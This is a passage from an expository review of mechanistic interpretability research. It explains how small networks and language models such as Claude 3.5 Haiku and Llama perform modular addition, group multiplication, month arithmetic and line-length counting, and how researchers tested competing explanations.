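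Scoring the predictions would take care, because it is easy to find false support for a plausible guess. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) gives the example of someone who expects a network to contain a dog head detector. The layer just before that detector already has detectors for snouts, fur and eyes. A linear probe can combine these to predict very accurately whether a dog's head is present, so the dog head detector seems to be a layer earlier than it is. If researchers scored predictions with probes alone, they would count many wrong ones as correct, and the network would look less surprising than it was. They would do better to count a prediction as correct only after examining what the layer's features respond to and how the weights build them.

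With such scores, researchers could test across a whole layer whether the circuits method explains only intuitive features. If so, its success rate should fall sharply as surprise rises. The high-low frequency detectors cannot show whether it does, because they are a single family and nobody recorded a prediction before the group found them.

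## Unexpected algorithms in small networks, and how they were checked

Intuition becomes less reliable for judging an explanation as the mechanism gets more surprising. When researchers say that a neuron detects curves, other people can look at the evidence and tell roughly whether the claim makes sense. They don't know what to expect from a mechanism nobody had imagined, and hindsight can make a wrong account of it seem natural. Some researchers have therefore studied networks small enough to test on every possible input. These networks learned to do arithmetic by methods few programmers would choose, and later researchers corrected or completed several of the explanations.

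### Addition by rotation

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. Five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock, because the count starts again after twelve. Addition modulo 7 counts from 0 to 6 and then returns to 0, so 5 + 4 = 2. A programmer would add the numbers and subtract 7 if the total was 7 or more.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer to add modulo 113. Transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, use a mechanism called attention to combine information from different positions in the input, and they also have ordinary layers of neurons. This one had a single layer of attention and 512 neurons. It received each number as a separate symbol, with no indication that 5 comes after 4.

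The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest, so it had memorized the training examples. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get nearly all the other sums right too. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

According to Nanda and colleagues, the trained network turns each number into an angle. It picks a frequency k, sets w = 2πk/113, and represents the number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of a point on a circle. It then adds the two angles with the standard trigonometric identities:

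cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Finally, it gives each candidate answer c a score, which is a weighted sum over several frequencies:

score(c) = α₁ cos(w₁(a + b − c)) + α₂ cos(w₂(a + b − c)) + …

Every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer, and the network chooses the answer with the highest score.

The sum 5 + 4 modulo 7 can be worked out by hand. With k = 1, each step around the circle is 360°/7, or about 51.4°. The number 5 is at 257.1°, with coordinates (−0.22, −0.97), and 4 is at 205.7°, with coordinates (−0.90, −0.43). The first identity gives (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) ≈ −0.22, and the second gives (−0.97)(−0.90) + (−0.22)(−0.43) ≈ 0.97. The point (−0.22, 0.97) is at 102.9°, which is two steps around the circle, so the answer is 2. The table shows every candidate's score, first with k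 = 1 alone and then with k = 2 added at equal weight.

| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| k = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Total | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

The second frequency increases the correct answer's lead from 0.38 to 1.60, because both waves are high only at the correct answer. Extra frequencies matter much more modulo 113, where with any single frequency the highest-scoring wrong answer scores only about 0.0015 less than the right one.

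### The evidence for the rotation account

Nanda and colleagues first examined the weights that turn each number into the network's internal representation. They applied a Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern into waves of different frequencies. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were noticeably present, and the later layers used five of them. Random weights would have contained all 56.

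The final scores also followed the formula. A sum of five cosines, one for each key frequency, accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores across all addition problems and candidate answers. In the layer between the input and the scores, 433 of the 512 neurons responded mainly to one frequency.

These results show that the network contains the parts the algorithm needs, but not that it depends on them. To test whether it does, the researchers removed one frequency at a time from the scores. Removing any of the five key frequencies greatly increased the network's loss, a measure of its error, while removing any other did no harm. Keeping only the components at the key frequencies reduced the loss by 70%, apparently because the other components had been noise.

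They also used the explanation to study how the network learned, using two measures. Restricted loss tracks how well the network does with only the key frequencies, and excluded loss tracks how well it does on its training examples without them. During the first 1,400 passes through its training examples, the network memorized them. From then until about pass 9,400, its ordinary test results hardly changed, but it relied increasingly on the key frequencies. Its test results improved suddenly only after that, as it shed what it had memorized. If the explanation fitted the finished network only by coincidence, the measures would be unlikely to show such orderly progress. But the researchers could calculate them only because they already knew which frequencies the finished network used.

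### A second algorithm for the same sums

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that a slightly different network does the same task in another way. They trained one transformer with normal attention and another with attention fixed to weight the two numbers equally. Both learned to add modulo 59 and placed the numbers on circles. The normal one used the rotation method, which the researchers named the Clock. The other used a method they named the Pizza and described as "less intuitive, but comprehensible".

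Pizza networks average the two points instead of adding their angles. In the example modulo 7, the midpoint between 5 and 4 lies inside the circle at 231.4°. The midpoint between 6 and 3 lies in the same direction but closer to the centre. The midpoint for 1 + 1 is at 51.4°, directly opposite. All three sums equal 2, and all three midpoints lie on one line through the centre. Each answer has its own line, so the network can find the answer by finding the line closest to the midpoint. The regions around the lines look like slices of a pizza, and each answer has two opposite slices.

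The method has a weakness. When the two numbers are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, their midpoint is close to the centre, where all the slices meet. The formula for the scores contains an extra factor that reflects this:

Pizza score(c) = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

For the correct answer, the second cosine is 1, so the score depends only on the difference between the two inputs. The table shows this for the sums that equal 2 modulo 7, again with k = 1.

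| Sum | Clock score of the correct answer | Pizza score of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 + 4 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 2 + 0 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| 6 + 3 | 1.00 | 0.22 |

Zhong and colleagues looked for this pattern in the networks. In the fixed-attention network, but not in the normal one, the correct answer's score depended strongly on the difference between the inputs. They also nudged each input's representation and measured how the scores changed. In a Pizza network only the average of the two representations matters, so nudging either one should have the same effect. The similarity between the two effects was 99% in the fixed-attention network and 33% in the normal one.

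Much of the earlier kind of evidence couldn't have distinguished the Clock method from the Pizza method, because both use circles and a few key frequencies. When the researchers reduced the fixed-attention network to one circle at a time, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its scores, but the Clock formula, though wrong, still accounted for about 75%. Someone who hadn't thought of the Pizza method might have attributed the remaining 25% to noise.

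Nanda and colleagues' account was right for their own network, but it did not apply to every network that learns the task. The Pizza algorithm doesn't account for all the remaining networks either. Zhong and colleagues found clearly circular representations in only about 34% of the one-layer transformers they trained, and in about 6 to 12% of those with two to four layers. They left most of the others unexplained.

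McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) later argued, in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of one general strategy. Each neuron responds to a group of candidate answers that are close together on its own circle, and neurons with different frequencies group the answers differently. Only the correct answer is in the group of every active neuron. The strategy resembles using the Chinese Remainder Theorem to identify a whole number between 0 and 90 by its remainders after division by 7 and 13. If the remainders are 3 and 10, the number must be 10.

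A high-frequency neuron's activation seems to rise and fall many times as the input increases, but McCracken and colleagues reordered the inputs so that it rises and falls once. After this reordering, neurons from Clock networks, Pizza networks and simpler networks without attention looked much alike. Whether the networks use one algorithm or two therefore depends on how detailed the description is. A description of the general strategy covers more networks, but it doesn't by itself predict that a Pizza network will be less confident on 6 + 3 than on 1 + 1.

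The wrong mathematical tool can also make an understandable network look incomprehensible. Earlier studies of modular multiplication had found that networks seemed to use nearly all frequencies, which suggested a less interpretable method than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this result to the studies' use of a Fourier transform suited to addition. If each number is written as a power of a suitable base, multiplying the numbers means adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 4 is 3⁴ and 5 is 3⁵, so their product is 3⁹, which equals 3³, or 6. When analyzed with a transform designed for multiplication, a network that multiplied modulo 113 turned out to use only a few frequencies, much as a Clock does.

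A researcher with only the first transform could have concluded that the network used alien concepts beyond human understanding. The right transform was already in mathematics textbooks, but the mathematics needed to understand other networks might not be.

### Three accounts of combining permutations

A harder task, combining permutations, led to a longer dispute. A permutation is a way of rearranging objects, such as five cards, which have 120 permutations. Performing one of these after another always gives one of the 120. Mathematicians call such a system a group and call combining its elements multiplication. Unlike in addition, the order matters. The network receives two permutations as arbitrary symbols and must output their product.

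Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, extended the rotation account to this task. Mathematicians can assign a matrix, a square grid of numbers, to each permutation so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the permutations. Such an assignment is a representation, and the basic ones, from which all others can be built, are irreducible. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the network stores the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b) for its two inputs and multiplies them to get ρ(ab). For every candidate answer c, it then calculates

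score(c) = trace of ρ(ab) ρ(c⁻¹)

where c⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes c, and the trace is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. If c is correct, the two permutations cancel and leave the matrix that changes nothing, which has the largest possible trace. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the method reduces to the Clock.

The evidence looked as good as it had for addition. Two representations accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the network's scores, and the network encoded its inputs in only 17 of a possible 120 dimensions. The researchers could recover the product matrices ρ(ab) from the neurons' activations almost exactly. Removing the part of the activations that encoded this matrix for the more important representation raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, worse than random guessing, while removing the other parts did no harm. But the account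 didn't explain how neurons that only add and set negative results to zero would multiply matrices.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network on the same task but concluded that its neurons sort permutations into sets called cosets. One coset, for example, contains every permutation that moves the first card to the third position. They found no evidence that the network multiplies matrices, except in the trivial case where the matrix is a single number, +1 or −1.

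Suppose one neuron helps to determine whether the combined permutation moves the first card to the fifth position. The first permutation moves that card to some intermediate position, and the second moves the card in some position to the fifth. The first card ends up fifth only if those two positions are the same. The neuron can detect a match by adding two numbers. In a simplified version, positions 1 to 5 contribute 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 through the first input, and the same values with opposite signs through the second, so the total is zero if the positions match.

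If the first permutation moves the card to position 3 and the second takes the card from position 4, the total is 0 + 2 = 2. The neuron fires, which rules out every answer that puts the first card fifth. If the second permutation takes the card from position 2 instead, the total is −2. The cut-off at zero turns this into 0, the same output as for a match, so the network needs another neuron with the signs reversed. Twenty-five such checks, one for each pair of starting and final positions, are enough to identify any of the 120 permutations.

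Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on permutations of five objects and 100 on permutations of six. More than 99% of the neurons varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than overall, and most hardly varied within them at all. The researchers also tested the account by changing the networks. Reversing the signs of both inputs left accuracy at 100%, because the totals that were zero stayed zero, but reversing the sign of only one input reduced accuracy to zero. When the researchers replaced the cut-off at zero with the absolute value, so that every mismatch would make a neuron fire, accuracy stayed at 100% and the loss fell, which would not be expected from the matrix account.

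They could also explain why the matrix account had fitted so well. Apart from the simple +1 or −1 representation, the networks most often learned one in which the trace is one less than the number of cards that the combined permutation and the candidate put in the same place. A network that counts matching cards will therefore produce scores that follow the trace, even if it never multiplies matrices.

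*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) found that both groups had described the individual neurons correctly but missed how they work together. Each neuron uses a single irreducible representation, as Chughtai and colleagues had reported, and also responds to cosets. Both facts follow if the network has learned what Wu and colleagues call a ρ-set, a small set of vectors that the representation's matrices only rearrange. For five cards, the usual ρ-set is five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, the counterpart of a tetrahedron's corners in three, and each permutation of the cards rearranges them.

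The network has neurons for every pair of vectors b and b′ in the set. Together they compute

score(z) = − Σ [b · ρ(x⁻¹ z y⁻¹) b′] × max(0, a · (b − b′))

where x and y are the inputs, z is a candidate answer and a is a fixed vector. The first factor measures how closely b matches b′ after the matrix has moved it, and the second is a weight. A close match lowers the score, but a pair with b = b′ has a weight of zero. If z is correct, the matrix moves nothing, so the only exact matches are the pairs that don't count. If z is wrong, the matrix moves some vectors onto others, and the resulting matches lower the score.

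This account also explained something Chughtai and colleagues had found but not explained: networks learned one four-dimensional representation much more often than another of the same size. The first needs a set of only five vectors, and so at least 25 neurons, while the second needs ten vectors and 100 neurons. Across all the representations, the fewer vectors one needed, the more often networks learned it. Wu and colleagues had not used those frequencies to build their account, so the match is better evidence for it than another close fit to the weights would be.

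### Proofs as tests of explanations

Wu and colleagues also tested the explanations by using them to prove how accurate a network is. They adapted the method from work by Gross and colleagues on a network that finds the largest of four numbers.

Researchers first build an idealized network that works exactly as the explanation describes, somewhat like the artificial curve neurons built for InceptionV1. A program then calculates how far the correct answer's score leads the other answers' scores in the idealized network, and finds an upper limit on how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealized ones. If the lead is larger than that limit, the real network must give the correct answer. The share of inputs that pass this test is a guaranteed minimum for the real network's accuracy.

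The guarantee holds even if the explanation is false, because it doesn't depend on the two networks agreeing. A poor explanation produces an idealized network unlike the real one, so the limit is large and the program can guarantee little. Trying all 14,400 pairs of inputs also gives the exact accuracy of a network this small, and took 2.2 seconds on average. The proof is interesting only because a good explanation should give nearly the same result with less calculation.

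The coset account guaranteed an accuracy of 0% for all 100 networks trained on permutations of five objects. The ρ-set account guaranteed at least 95% for 45 of them, but nothing for about half. Computing its guarantee took 0.75 seconds on average, about a third of the time needed to try every pair. When the researchers examined the failures, they found that many of these networks did not work as the account describes. In some, the vector a differed between neurons that should have shared it, and others lacked neurons for certain pairs.

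Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee of 0% doesn't refute the coset account. They had to turn an informal explanation into a program, and they may have made the program more pessimistic than necessary. The coset account doesn't specify how large the neurons' responses must be when the total isn't zero, or how the final layer should use them, so many networks could fit the description and still get most answers wrong.

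Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network for which they knew the coset account could not be right, and the results pointed in the same direction as before. The interventions could have ruled out the coset account if they had gone the other way, but an incorrect account could also pass them. A successful intervention supports an explanation only to the extent that the alternatives predict a different result, though researchers often treat it as final confirmation. This is a serious concern for explanations of unintuitive features, because when a mechanism is unfamiliar, nobody may have thought of the right alternative yet.

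These studies also had favourable conditions. *Can small transformers learn the language of Coxeter groups?* (2026) points out that the mathematical solution was already well known in all of them, so researchers could compare each circuit with a known algorithm. It also gave them an idea of what to look for. Chughtai and colleagues found matrices, which they had good reason to look for because mathematicians use matrices to study groups.

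### Predictions made before training

*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, every neuron settles on a single irreducible representation (together with its complex conjugate, if it contains complex numbers). The proof covers any finite group, but it assumes that neurons square their inputs instead of setting negative inputs to zero, and that training uses the complete multiplication table. It therefore supports an observation that all three accounts of the permutation networks must fit, but doesn't settle how the neurons in an ordinary network work together.

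The theorem does not determine which representations a network will learn for a group like the permutations. In September 2026, *Math for AI safety* still described this as something researchers discover after the fact. Later that year, in *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, Jeong, Kim and Hwang narrowed the possibilities in advance. They argued that the network needs the whole of at least one representation that distinguishes all the permutations. For five objects, there are exactly two smallest options, each occupying 16 of the 120 dimensions available for representing the inputs.

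This gave the researchers testable predictions. When they confined a network to one of the two 16-dimensional spaces from the start, it learned the task in 150 steps, while an unrestricted network typically took 64,050. A network confined to a random space of the same size got less than 1% of the test pairs right.

They also removed every representation that distinguishes all permutations. This left the network with only each permutation's parity, which is whether it takes an even or odd number of swaps. There are 60 permutations of each parity, so the network should be right about one time in 60. The researchers could calculate the exact number of correct answers in advance from how the data was split into training and test pairs. The number was 149 out of 8,640, and all ten networks matched it exactly.

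Their results also bear on the dispute over permutations. The coset description from earlier work identifies a five-dimensional space, and a network confined to it reached only 1.7% accuracy. It reached 100% after the researchers added the missing dimensions, for a total of 17. This supports Wu and colleagues' claim that the coset account was incomplete, but it does not show that their ρ-set account is right, because a network could use the same 17 dimensions in several ways.

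Unrestricted networks mostly matched the theory's prediction, with a median of 90.5% of their input representation in one of the two spaces, compared with 13.3% expected by chance. But eight of the twenty had only 33 to 57% there and still solved the task, so the prediction describes only a tendency. The method also requires a task with a known symmetry. People can write down the symmetry for permutations, but not for recognizing dogs, or even for a language model that does addition among thousands of other things.

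### Presence, use and role

In hindsight, the researchers disagreed much less about what these networks contain than about what the parts do. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish between claims that information is present in a network, claims that the network uses it, and claims about its role in the computation. Each kind of claim needs more evidence than the one before. Hu and colleagues don't intend this as a fixed sequence, since learning about a part's role may lead researchers to reconsider whether they picked out the right part.

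If a researcher can read information from a network's activations, the information is present. The researcher can test whether the network uses it by removing or changing it and checking whether the output changes as expected. Neither result establishes what role the information plays in the computation. Chughtai and colleagues could read the product matrices from the activations, and removing them ruined the network's performance. Both findings still hold, but the network apparently doesn't get its answer by multiplying matrices.

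Interventions can also mislead researchers about a part's role because the rest of the system reacts to them. Hu and colleagues give an example from zebra finches. Temporarily silencing one brain region disrupts the birds' singing at once, but they recover after permanent damage to the same region. Later parts of a language model can also partly make up for a part that researchers remove. To establish a part's role, researchers need to find cases where the competing accounts predict different results and test those cases, as Zhong and colleagues did when they compared sums with the same answer.

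Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make a related point in *Position* with two iron filings, only one of which is magnetized. They look and weigh the same, and nobody could tell them apart without a magnet. Similarly, a set of tests can only narrow the possible explanations to those that predict the same results on those tests. An explanation of an unfamiliar feature is therefore always relative to the tests researchers have tried, and a new kind of test may distinguish explanations that had seemed equivalent.

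The tools for observing a network can also mislead. Geirhos and colleagues showed in 2024 that feature visualizations can be made misleading, and Hu and colleagues cite their work as evidence that such images can look convincing while having little to do with the computation they are supposed to explain. This is a particular problem for unexpected features. A misleading image of a curve detector would probably look wrong to researchers who expected curves, but they would have no such expectation for a neuron they had never imagined.

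A neuron may respond differently to an image generated to excite it than to ordinary photographs. Researchers can avoid this problem for the networks in this section by running every possible input, but they cannot do that with InceptionV1. The account of high-low frequency detectors is less vulnerable because it does not depend on generated images alone.

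## Unexpected mechanisms in language models

High-low frequency detectors are in the early layers of an image classifier, and the networks that added by rotation were small and learned only arithmetic. A large language model learns from ordinary text and uses the same weights for thousands of tasks, so the circuits method may not work on it even though it worked on the simpler networks. Since 2022, researchers have nonetheless worked out parts of several mechanisms in language models that most people would not have guessed. The best-studied ones add numbers, count characters and keep track of a board game.

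A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts the next one. For each token it keeps a long list of activations, and every layer adds to the values in that list.

### Attribution graphs

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced computations in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model released by Anthropic in 2024. Most of the model's neurons are polysemantic, so the researchers replaced them with 30 million rarely active features, trained to reproduce the neurons' outputs from the same inputs. For a single prompt, they calculated how strongly each active feature raised or lowered the activity of later features and the score of the final answer. They then removed the weak connections and grouped similar features by hand to produce an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps from prompt to answer.

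When the prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph led from Dallas to Texas to Austin. But the graph describes the substitute, which only approximates the model, and it takes the attention patterns as given. The researchers therefore test each graph by changing features in the model itself. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". They report that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and call their published examples existence proofs.

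### Two paths to one sum

One of these examples is the sum 36 + 59, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) first investigated in a companion paper on the method. The attribution graph contains two parallel paths. One estimates the answer, using a feature for adding a number near 36 to one near 60, and leads to "the sum is near 92". The other finds the last digit, using a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, and leads to "the sum ends in 5". A programmer would instead expect a model either to have memorized the answer or to add the digits from right to left and carry the one.

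The model needs both paths to get 95. One gives a rough estimate, and the other gives the last digit, 5. Numbers that end in 5 are ten apart, so the estimate only has to be within five of the right answer.

The last-digit feature also fires in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In a table of astronomical measurements, it fired where an observation had begun at minute 6 and the previous ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes. It also fired in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year. The journal published its first volume in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, which matches the last digit of 9 + 9. This is strong evidence for what the feature does, because the researchers had found it on a different kind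 of problem.

Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model how it had arrived at 95. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The attribution graph for the answer in that conversation contained the same two paths as before, with no carrying. They explain that a model learns to describe arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text, but learns to do arithmetic through a separate process. Researchers therefore can't rely on a model's own account to reveal an unexpected mechanism.

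The mechanism is unexpected but not hard to describe. People who estimate a bill and check its last digit do something similar, though few would add two numbers that way.

### Numbers as positions on circles

The graph for 36 + 59 does not explain how the model stores a number like 36. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied this in three open models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They concluded that the models store a number as a point on a generalized helix, which combines a straight line with several circles:

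number a → a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

On the circle with T = 10, a point returns to its starting position every ten numbers, so its position gives the last digit. The circle with T = 2 separates odd numbers from even ones, and the straight line gives the overall size. In decimal numerals, the last digit similarly repeats every ten numbers and the last two digits every hundred.

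To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers ran it on a sum with the wrong first number. Partway through, they replaced the activations for that number with those for the right one, and measured how much the score of the right answer rose. With the model's own activations, it rose by up to 8.34. With activations reconstructed from the helix, which has only nine terms, it rose by up to 7.21. With a nine-term polynomial in the number (a, a², a³ and so on), it rose by only 3.09. The helix had no relevant effect when the researchers shuffled the order of the numbers before fitting it, so the formula would not fit just any data.

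Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by rotation, the "Clock" method found earlier in small networks. In GPT-J, attention copies the two numbers to the last token, neurons in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the addition itself, the step in which the neurons combine two helices into one. The helix for the sum also had less effect in Llama than in the other two models.

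### Whether the accounts of addition conflict

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had already studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama models and reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They found that the models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single algorithm. They describe many neurons that each respond to a simple pattern in the problem and slightly raise the scores of the answers that fit it. One neuron in Llama, for example, fires for subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180. Others fire when the first number is even, or when the answer leaves a certain remainder after division by a given number.

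For each of the four basic arithmetic operations, researchers took the 3,200 most important neurons and checked whether the problems that activated each one matched a pattern from their list. This classified 91% of the neurons. They then removed all the neurons for one pattern at a time. Accuracy on problems that fitted the pattern fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and it fell less on other problems.

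The two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. Nikankin and colleagues' account treats a neuron that fires whenever a sum ends in 5 as a heuristic, while Kantamneni and Tegmark's treats it as part of a wave with a period of ten. The first account describes what individual neurons do, and the second mainly describes the format in which the model stores numbers. A collection of simple neurons could perform the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate.

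*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) identifies 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B, about 0.2% of that layer, that account for most of the layer's contribution to addition. Setting their outputs to zero reduced the model's accuracy from 95% to 24%. Removing all the other neurons in the layer instead reduced accuracy only to 86%.

The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group writes its result to the circle with the same period. In the period-2 group, one neuron responds to an even number plus an odd number, which gives an odd sum, and another responds to two even numbers, which give an even sum. Each looks like a heuristic from Nikankin and colleagues' list, but together they set the model's position on one of Kantamneni and Tegmark's circles. Without these two neurons, the model shifted some of its confidence to neighbouring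 answers, such as 13 or 15 when the answer was 14.

These accounts partly disagree. Nikankin and colleagues regard circular features as only part of the mechanism, and their heuristics account also covers multiplication and division. Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix did worse than a general-purpose summary of the activations when GPT-J had to multiply by 1.5 or do integer division, so the heuristics may describe those operations better. The two-path account concerns a different model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its rough-size path may correspond to the helix's straight line and largest circle, and its last-digit path to the circle with a period of ten, but nobody has shown this.

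### Six months after August

Feucht and colleagues were mainly interested in a different kind of question, such as which month comes six months after August. Earlier research had found that language models place the twelve months around a circle in their activations, and that small networks add by rotating around a circle. The natural guess was that Llama starts at August and moves halfway around the circle.

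Llama instead converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. It does the same with days of the week and hours of the day, using nearly the same few neurons each time.

The strongest evidence comes from moving activations between prompts. The researchers searched for a small set of directions that carried the calculation's result. They recorded the model's activations along these directions while it worked on 6 + 8, then inserted them while it answered an unrelated question about months. The model tended to answer "February". The transfer worked about as often as the model normally answers such questions correctly.

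Researchers also moved activations in the other direction, from "six months after August" to an ordinary addition problem. Llama tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114, and never the name of a month. If it had calculated the month by rotating around the year, it would have answered February, or perhaps 2. Across all such tests, it gave the expected sum, with or without the extra hundred, more than 60% of the time. It also distinguished sums of 3 from sums of 15, although both correspond to March.

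This also helped explain some of the model's mistakes. For questions such as "twenty months after October", which Llama answered wrongly, the transplanted activations still produced the correct sum of 30 in 63% of the tests. In those cases the model had added correctly but converted the sum to the wrong month.

Published work on circles and rotation gave reason to expect a different mechanism, but the evidence went against that expectation. The mechanism is therefore clearly unexpected, although it is easy to understand. For the high-low frequency detectors, by contrast, we have to take the researchers' word that they were surprised.

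When Feucht and colleagues changed the sum directly by moving the model's position on the circles, they had to make the change ten times larger than the model's normal activations. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary by Goodfire, the company behind the work, calls the account "compelling, but incomplete" for that reason. The researchers also did not study how Llama turns 14 into February, and their account covers only one model.

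### Features that are curves

A circle of numbers doesn't fit the usual definition of a feature as a single direction, since it takes at least two dimensions. In a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Olah argued that this matters less than it seems. The note separated two ideas that researchers had been calling "linear". The first is that each feature is a single direction. The second is that features add together and that a stronger feature is a longer version of the same vector. Olah considered the second much more important, and a circle or another curve can satisfy it. Each point on the curve then behaves like an ordinary one-directional feature, and nearby points have similar meanings. Researchers call such a curve a feature manifold.

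A dictionary of single directions can approximate a curve by placing features along it, but a list of those features doesn't show that they lie on the same curve. This limitation mattered when Anthropic's researchers studied how a model counts characters.

### Counting to the end of a line

Much of the text that language models train on, such as old emails and source code, has a fixed line width. To predict where a line breaks, a model has to compute how many characters the line already contains, how long the earlier lines were, and whether the next word will fit. A person can see this at a glance, but a model receives only a number for each token. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* that Claude 3.5 Haiku learns the correct width by about the third line, and investigated how.

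They first found ten features that each respond to a range of positions in the line, such as 35 to 55 characters or 45 to 65. The features overlap and together cover the whole line, much as a family of curve detectors covers all orientations. When they averaged the model's activations for each character count from 1 to 150, the averages formed one smooth, twisting curve. Six dimensions captured 95% of the curve's variation.

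A linear probe would have missed the curve along which the model stores the character count. The probe can predict the count from the activations almost perfectly (with an R² of 0.985), which might suggest a straight line. A straight line would work badly because it would have to be extremely long to keep 150 counts clearly apart, and it would make the end of a line of text hard to detect.

Some attention heads detect the end of a line of text by comparing the current count with the width of earlier lines. They can transform the two representations and measure how closely they align. If both representations lay along a straight line, this would multiply the two numbers. A count of 45 in a line of width 50 gives 2,250 with 5 spaces left, while a count of 50 in a line of width 60 gives 3,000 with 10 left, so a larger product doesn't mean the line is closer to its end.

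On a curve, the head can rotate one representation before comparing it with the other. Suppose, to simplify, that the model stored both numbers on a clock face with 60 marks, so that each character moved a hand by 6°. A head that turned the count's hand forward by five marks would then compute

match = cos(6° × (characters left − 5))

which is highest when five characters are left, whatever the width of the line. The table shows this for two heads, one that turns the hand by five marks and one that turns it by fifteen.

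| Characters left | 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head that turns by 5 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.00 |
| Head that turns by 15 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

With only the first head, the model couldn't distinguish a full line from one with ten characters left. The second head separates these cases. Claude 3.5 Haiku combines several heads with different rotations in the same way. Gurnee and colleagues found that one of its heads alone could not distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, but that the heads together distinguish all the distances.

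The model then compares the space left with the length of the word it predicts next. It stores these two quantities at right angles, so a single flat boundary separates the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't.

The researchers tested the account by changing the model's count. In one text, the line was 42 characters long and the next word, "aluminum", was slightly too long to fit. Replacing the count within the six-dimensional space was enough to change whether the model started a new line. Removing the space altogether seriously harmed the model's predictions only where a line break was due. The researchers also used the account to design character sequences that disrupt the model's counting, and they compare these sequences to visual illusions.

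Barez and colleagues point out that researchers had found neurons that track line length in an older kind of language model by 2015 or 2016. But nobody seems to have predicted that a model would compare two lengths by rotating one curve against another. This method also comes closer than the other cases to being hard to describe. "Character count" is a good label for the curve, but the curve lies in six dimensions, which people can't picture, so they have to rely on formulas, projections or a simpler stand-in such as a clock face.

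Other models seem to vary. In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, Sinii and Balagansky (2026) looked for the same behaviour in openly available models. They found that size alone did not determine how well a model predicts line breaks, and that automatically written descriptions of the counting features could be wrong. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar tested four related quantities, including the depth of nested brackets and a position in a table. They found similar curves when a model could work out the quantity from individual tokens, but when it had to combine information from several places or extract meaning, the representations had more dimensions or no coherent shape.

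### Training a model toward the explanation

If circles and curves help a model to add and count, making them more regular should improve its answers. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tried this with Llama-3.1-8B in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*. They trained the model to place the starting month and the number of months to add at the correct points on their respective circles, without giving it feedback on its answers.

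The model's accuracy on 1,074 questions about months rose from 36.3% to 73.3%, slightly above the 71.9% it reached after ordinary training on the correct answers. In a similar experiment on line breaks, the average error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3, while ordinary training reduced it to 4.6. The account of the circles was therefore accurate enough to be useful.

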